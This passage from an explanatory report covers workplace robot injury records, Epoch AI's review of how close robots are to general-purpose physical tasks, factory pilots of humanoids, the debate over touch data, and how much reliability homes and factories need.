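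Recall records can't show these rates, because they count every vehicle that could make an error, including those that never did. A company that looks carefully for flaws may also issue more recalls than one that doesn't.

### Robots outside cages and factories

Mobile robots were involved in only seven of the 41 deaths in Layne's study and 64 of the 1,076 claims in Ohio. There were probably far fewer mobile robots than fixed ones for much of the period, so these counts don't show that mobile robots are safer. They can also injure people when they restart after a stoppage. Layne describes a worker who was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it started again and crushed the worker. A forklift that moves around a warehouse has no fixed cage whose gate could stop it when someone approaches.

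Injuries from newer kinds of robot are also hard to count. NIOSH's *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types* explains that there are no standard codes for robot injuries and injury databases lack details of how accidents happened. NIOSH therefore investigates individual deaths, which can reveal a hazard before there are enough cases for statistics.

The workplace records would also miss most accidents with household robots. The census of fatal work injuries, OSHA's files and the Ohio insurance claims might all include an accident in which a humanoid injured a technician who had come to repair it, but none would include one in which it injured a child at home. A company could therefore have a good workplace safety record while its robots were injuring customers.

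Public registers fill part of this gap, but some entries rest on weaker evidence than others. The Machine Record accepts a case supported by one document from a regulator or court, or by news reports from two independent outlets. Among official documents, an accident investigation gives findings, while a complaint that starts a lawsuit gives only one side's allegations. A video can show that a robot hit someone, but it rarely shows which sensor reading or command made the robot move.

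## How far robots are from all-purpose work

Most of the robots in the injury records did one job in one place. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI by Rivière and Denain (2026), examines 14 tasks to find out how well robots can do other physical jobs. Epoch AI is an organisation that studies trends in AI.

### Epoch AI's review of 14 tasks

Rivière and Denain defined each task and looked for the robot that did it best, whatever its shape. They judged the robot's reliability, speed, cost and ability to cope with new objects and places. They left out robots that follow a fixed script or that a person steers, which excludes most industrial robots now in use. They then placed each task on a five-level scale.

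| Level | Meaning | Tasks in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in the laboratory | Robots have shown single skills under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash |
| Validated in the laboratory | Robots have shown most of the skills with reasonable reliability | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
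| Pilot | Robots do the task in a limited number of real places | Transporting a person inside a building; delivering food |
| Production | Robots do the task commercially, to the standard the job requires | Picking varied items in a warehouse; inspecting things underwater |

Amazon's Vulcan is a warehouse robot arm that handles goods from books to bags of sweets and calls a person when it can't manage an item. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. These figures come from interviews, so they are weaker evidence than a published trial.

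Robots are far from being able to assemble furniture. In the closest demonstration, a robot in Berkeley held planks in place while a person did all the screwing. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles. In cooking, some chefs use robot arms to grill meat, but people peel and cut the ingredients first. No general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad, and none had learned a new recipe from a few demonstrations.

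The levels depend heavily on how Rivière and Denain defined each task. Their laundry task allows the robot to take ten times as long as a person and excludes shirts that need unbuttoning. Their cooking task requires the robot to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, which they acknowledge is a harder standard than the one for furniture assembly. They put cable work on the second-lowest level because their test takes place inside a cramped computer case, although the battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability.

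Rivière and Denain consider speed a smaller problem than reliability. Robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, but they can work 20 hours a day. At a third of human speed, a robot working 20 hours does as much as a person does in six hours and 40 minutes, which is most of a shift, but at a tenth of human speed it does only two hours' worth of human work.

### Why transfer matters so much

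The review identifies transfer to new situations as the main obstacle. Few demonstrations showed a robot succeeding with objects, places or tasks that were not in its training data.

Physical Intelligence's robot used a key to open a lockbox and a door. It turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably learned those particular locks. A household robot that needed new training for every lock would be of little use, and a factory that had to turn the same key all day could buy a simpler machine that did it better. The skill would become valuable if the robot could open locks it had never seen.

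Warehouse picking robots face fewer unfamiliar conditions because a company can arrange the building around the robot and keep it that way. At home, people buy new pans, change the duvet and move the furniture. Laundry and tidying are the two household tasks with good evidence that robots can handle unfamiliar conditions. Physical Intelligence's robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. The company's tidying controller, trained in about 104 homes, did almost as well in new homes as a controller trained in those homes. Even for these tasks, nobody had shown that a robot could adapt to an unfamiliar appliance.

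The controllers that reached for an empty spot when someone moved the object support this diagnosis. But robots also need to become more reliable at tasks they have practised, as well as better at transferring skills to new ones. The key task came from the Robot Olympics, a set of manual challenges on which Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% success after task-specific training.

### Results since February 2026

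Some of the review's ratings are already out of date. It rated package sorting as validated in the laboratory, based on a one-hour video in which Figure's humanoid took about four times as long as a person. In May, Figure's robots sorted packages for 200 hours, and one nearly matched an intern's output over ten hours. That run took place at Figure's headquarters, but in the same month a humanoid sorted parcels at a China Post logistics site in Guangzhou, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). A rating of "pilot" would now be fairer for this task.

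The assessment of taking out the trash has changed less. As of February, two robots had done parts of the job, but neither had closed a bag. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that in July, Gemini Robotics 2 tied a bag in 44% of attempts. The task still belongs on the same level because a robot must also lift the bag out of its bin without tearing it and carry it outside.

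The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, arrived in November. 智东西 reports that it closed a toolbox lid in 93% of attempts and swept rubbish into a dustpan in 52%, while the earlier model used for comparison failed every attempt at both. But in July, Google DeepMind had reported a 32% success rate for Gemini Robotics 2 on a dustpan task. The two tests must have used different robots, tasks or models, so the rise from 0% to 52% doesn't show how much the technology improved in those four months.

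Google DeepMind also reported relative improvements of 30% to 100% in success rates across task types. A rise from 20% to 40% is a relative improvement of 100%, so this range doesn't show how many of the 200 or more tasks the robot can do reliably.

General-purpose language models have made a bigger difference. Rivière and Denain expected them to help mainly with planning, such as deciding where an object belongs. By November, Artificial Analysis was testing how well they could directly control a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, compared with 43 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

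Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode. If the navigation episodes all counted as full successes, these four tasks accounted for 40 of GPT-6.2 Astra's 61 successes, and it succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes on the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no laundry reached the washing machine. Figure had already shown a robot loading a dishwasher, so a specialised system can be much better at a particular household job.

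An earlier simulated contest, RoboColiseum, had similarly split results. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four language models beat specialised robot controllers at following instructions and understanding space, but all four did worse than the specialised controller Paimon at handling tasks such as opening doors and pouring. One model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the testers told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot with both hands.

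How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on how it is connected to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay in favour of letting language models operate robots, acknowledges that they respond slowly and may be less reliable than established robotic systems. Their slow responses make them better suited to deciding which cup to fetch than to catching a cup as it slips.

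### What factory pilots report

Companies have started testing humanoids and similar robots on real production lines, usually on one repetitive job. The Chinese company Aitu makes robots that separate pieces of fabric for sewing. It told Xinhua that the robots succeed in 97% of attempts with a single type of fabric and product, and that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. Its general manager, Lou Lingtong, said the robots still can't run a whole production process without people.

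Another company, PIABOT Robotics, said its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours at an electronics manufacturer without an error. That is one task every 12.6 seconds. Under the zero-failure bound, at 95% confidence, the robot's error rate could still be as high as one in about 760 tasks, or one every two hours and 40 minutes. This is strong evidence of reliability for one shift at one station, provided the company didn't choose its best run to report.

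The longest record comes from laundries. According to Rivière and Denain, Dyna Robotics' robots folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% of the towels passed the quality check. About 2,000 failed, or 22 a day, but a person can refold a towel in a few seconds.

The robot on the Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany was an Apollo 2 humanoid from the American company Apptronik. It picked loose metal brackets from bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in containers. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) explains that one Google DeepMind model managed the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

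Google DeepMind didn't disclose the number of trials or the pace of the line, and the 96% is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as one attempt. If it refers to single brackets, and errors are independent, all ten brackets in a container would be right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰). If it refers to whole containers, the robot was much more accurate on each bracket.

According to a Chinese news report, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋子乔, 2026), Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and fell only slightly in the move from a practice area to the real factory lines. That transfer is useful to a carmaker, for whom a few weeks of training is practical when the job lasts years, but a family can't spend weeks training a robot for each new chore.

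BMW is expanding its humanoid robot tests at plants in Spartanburg, in the United States, and Leipzig, in Germany, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). The expansion shows that BMW thinks the tests are worth continuing, but not that the robots are already cheaper than people, since a carmaker may also run tests to learn what robots can do.

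These figures don't include how often people intervened. A robot that completes 2,283 tasks saves a worker's shift if it works alone, but it may save no labor if a technician stays beside it.

### The dispute over touch, data and scale

Roboticists disagree about what it would take to get from single stations to all-purpose work. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at MIT, argued in 2025 that robots are unlikely to learn dexterity without touch data. He could be right. For example, two videos of a hand lifting a ripe tomato could look identical even though one grip is just firm enough and the other is about to split the skin. A controller that learned only from the videos couldn't tell the grips apart. Lou describes the same difficulty with fabric, which deforms if the robot grips too hard and slips if it grips too lightly.

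The best evidence against Brooks comes from Physical Intelligence, whose robots inserted keys and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. The creator of the Robot Olympics had expected both tasks to need force sensors. He admits in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he "wildly underestimated" what robots could do with vision and simple grippers. Cameras can detect some effects of force, such as a bending knife or a slipping key, and a controller may learn to use these cues from enough demonstrations.

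These results disprove the strongest version of the touch argument, that such tasks are impossible without force data. They don't show whether cameras are enough for dependable work, because about half of the attempts at the Robot Olympics tasks failed. To find out, researchers could train the same controller with and without touch sensors, give both versions equal practice and compare their failures over thousands of attempts. If the version without touch stopped improving at 95% while the other reached 99.9%, Brooks would be right that robots need touch to be reliable enough for factories.

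Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed in 2025 that companies instead engineer robots to do a useful job well enough to earn money, then use the data from that work to improve them. This addresses a shortage of training data for learned controllers, because nobody had a store of robot movements comparable to the existing text that language models could learn from. A fleet of 1,000 robots working 20 hours a day would record 100,000 hours in five days, as much as Xiaomi's collection of object-handling recordings.

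The weakness of this plan is that paid work is repetitive. Five days of parcel sorting would produce plenty of data on handling parcels but none on handling beds, saucepans or keys. The data would make the robots better at sorting parcels, and might teach them general skills such as recovering from a bad grip, but would help little with most household tasks. Goldberg's approach would therefore require robots to work in many different businesses before it produced an all-purpose robot.

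Other researchers and companies expect broad training on very large datasets to close the gap. Every leading company that Rivière and Denain found working on the hardest tasks starts from a robot foundation model. Toyota's experiments support this choice, since a broadly trained controller needed far fewer demonstrations to learn a new task. Training outside robotics may also help. Among 21 language models that Playground compared, those with higher coding scores usually controlled robots better.

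Brooks is also sceptical about language models. *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?* quotes him as saying, "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." The RoboColiseum results partly support him, because the models did well on instructions but poorly on handling. But "in any way" is now too strong, because a language model that fits a part onto a cart in ten scenes out of ten has solved at least one handling problem, if only in simulation.

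The three positions are compatible in practice. A company could start with a broadly trained controller, add touch sensors and improve it with data from paid work. The positions differ on which shortage matters most. If more demonstrations of the same kind keep making insertions more reliable, the main shortage is data. If reliability levels off, the robot probably lacks information that camera images can't supply.

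### Average performance and the growth of robotaxis

In 2022, 13 years after Google started its self-driving project, robotaxis were still rare. One explanation at the time was that AI benchmarks reward good average performance, while driving requires a car to perform well even in its worst moments. American drivers have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one death per

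100 × 100 million = 10 billion decisions.

A model that gets 99.9% of test cases right makes one mistake in 1,000, which seems hopelessly short of the human standard.

Waymo's fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars. Anyone who took the calculation to mean that robotaxis were decades away was too pessimistic, and part of the reason is that it treats every wrong decision as fatal. A car takes in new readings many times a second and can correct most of its mistakes before they matter. If only one wrong decision in 100,000 leads to a death, a car can make one wrong decision in 100,000 and still match the human rate:

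1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion.

Companies also made the problem easier by limiting where the cars could go, mapping the streets in advance and hiring people to give guidance remotely when the cars requested it.

The argument was right that averages can hide specific failures. Waymo's low crash rates didn't show that its cars would pass stopped school buses, drive into floodwater or enter closed freeway lanes. This problem is harder for household robots. A robotaxi does one job on roads with lane markings and traffic rules, and its remote staff see similar questions every day. A household robot would need its own safeguards for stoves, stairs, medicines and pets, so the success of robotaxis is only modest evidence that household robots will succeed soon.

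### How much reliability each setting needs

Rivière and Denain write that the range of tasks a robot can do and its robustness matter more in a home than its speed or its reliability on each task. A robot with 90% reliability would be useless in a factory, but they estimate that one that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would find a large home market even at about $20,000.

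The difference comes mostly from the cost of a failure. Suppose each success is worth v and each failure costs c. The robot is worth using if the value of its successes exceeds the cost of its failures, which means

failure rate < v ÷ (v + c).

The table applies this to four invented cases.

| Setting and task | Value of a success | Cost of a failure | Highest acceptable failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
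| Factory: placing a part | $0.10 | $50, because the line stops | 1 in 501 |
| Shop: fetching a bottle | $0.50 | $10, because someone must clean up | 1 in 21 |
| Home: folding a shirt | $0.25 | $0.25, because someone refolds it | 1 in 2 |
| Home: carrying hot oil | $1 | $1,000,000, because someone is burned | About 1 in 1,000,000 |

A factory needs its robots to be highly reliable at each task, but it can achieve this by keeping the lighting, bins and order of work the same, training its staff, and keeping other people away. A shop can't choose its customers, who may reach across the robot or leave a bag in its path. But shop staff are nearby to correct the robot's mistakes, and the shelves change less than a home does.

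The two household rows differ by a factor of 500,000, so a single reliability figure for a home robot is not very useful. A robot that does 40 small jobs a day at 90% reliability fails four times a day. Four badly folded shirts are a minor nuisance, but a family would not accept even one spill of hot oil in a year. A company could sell a robot that folds and tidies long before it could safely sell one that cooks, if it could ensure that the robot refused dangerous jobs. The formula also leaves out a moral limit, because a company can't justify burning a child by the amount of useful housework its robots do.

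### Forecasts and their basis

Playground has made the most specific forecast. In November 2026, the best language model fully completed one in ten of the hardest tasks on RoboDojo-RC, a test with real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 in model costs. The best system would complete about nine in ten of these tasks after another year at the pace of progress since September, or about a quarter at the slower pace of the past two years.

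The forecast also puts the future cost at about $12 per completed task and the time at about three minutes. These figures follow from

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate.

Today's cost of $115 per completed task, at a 10% success rate, implies about $11.50 per attempt. At the same cost per attempt, a 90% success rate would bring the cost per completed task down to about $12.80, close to Playground's rounded figure. Playground therefore assumes that the robot fails less often but that each attempt takes as long and costs as much as it does now. Cheaper or faster models would lower the cost further.

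The higher success rate is much less certain. To go from one success in ten to nine in ten, the odds of success must rise 81-fold in a year, while the slower trend would only triple them. The faster trend covers less than three months, and much of it comes from two models released eight days apart. Those models added 281 points to Playground's index, which multiplied the odds of outscoring a rival by about five (400 points multiply them by ten). Playground believes that AI companies have begun training language models specifically to control robots. If so, the jump could be the start of rapid progress or a single gain from work that nobody had tried before, and three months of results are too few to tell which.

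Lou expects slower progress in factories, with companies testing robots in individual processes until 2028 and coordinating them across several tasks between 2028 and 2030. Lou sells such robots and knows how long factories take to adopt them, but gives no calculation for these dates. The Chinese government aims to have the capacity to deploy humanoids and similar robots on the scale of 10,000 units by the end of 2026, but this target doesn't measure how well the robots work.

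The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because a robot can complete a test task years before a factory has fitted it into a production line. Neither forecast covers work in homes. Even if Playground's faster forecast is right, a family that gave its robot 40 such tasks a day would pay about $460 a day in model costs, and four of the tasks would fail.
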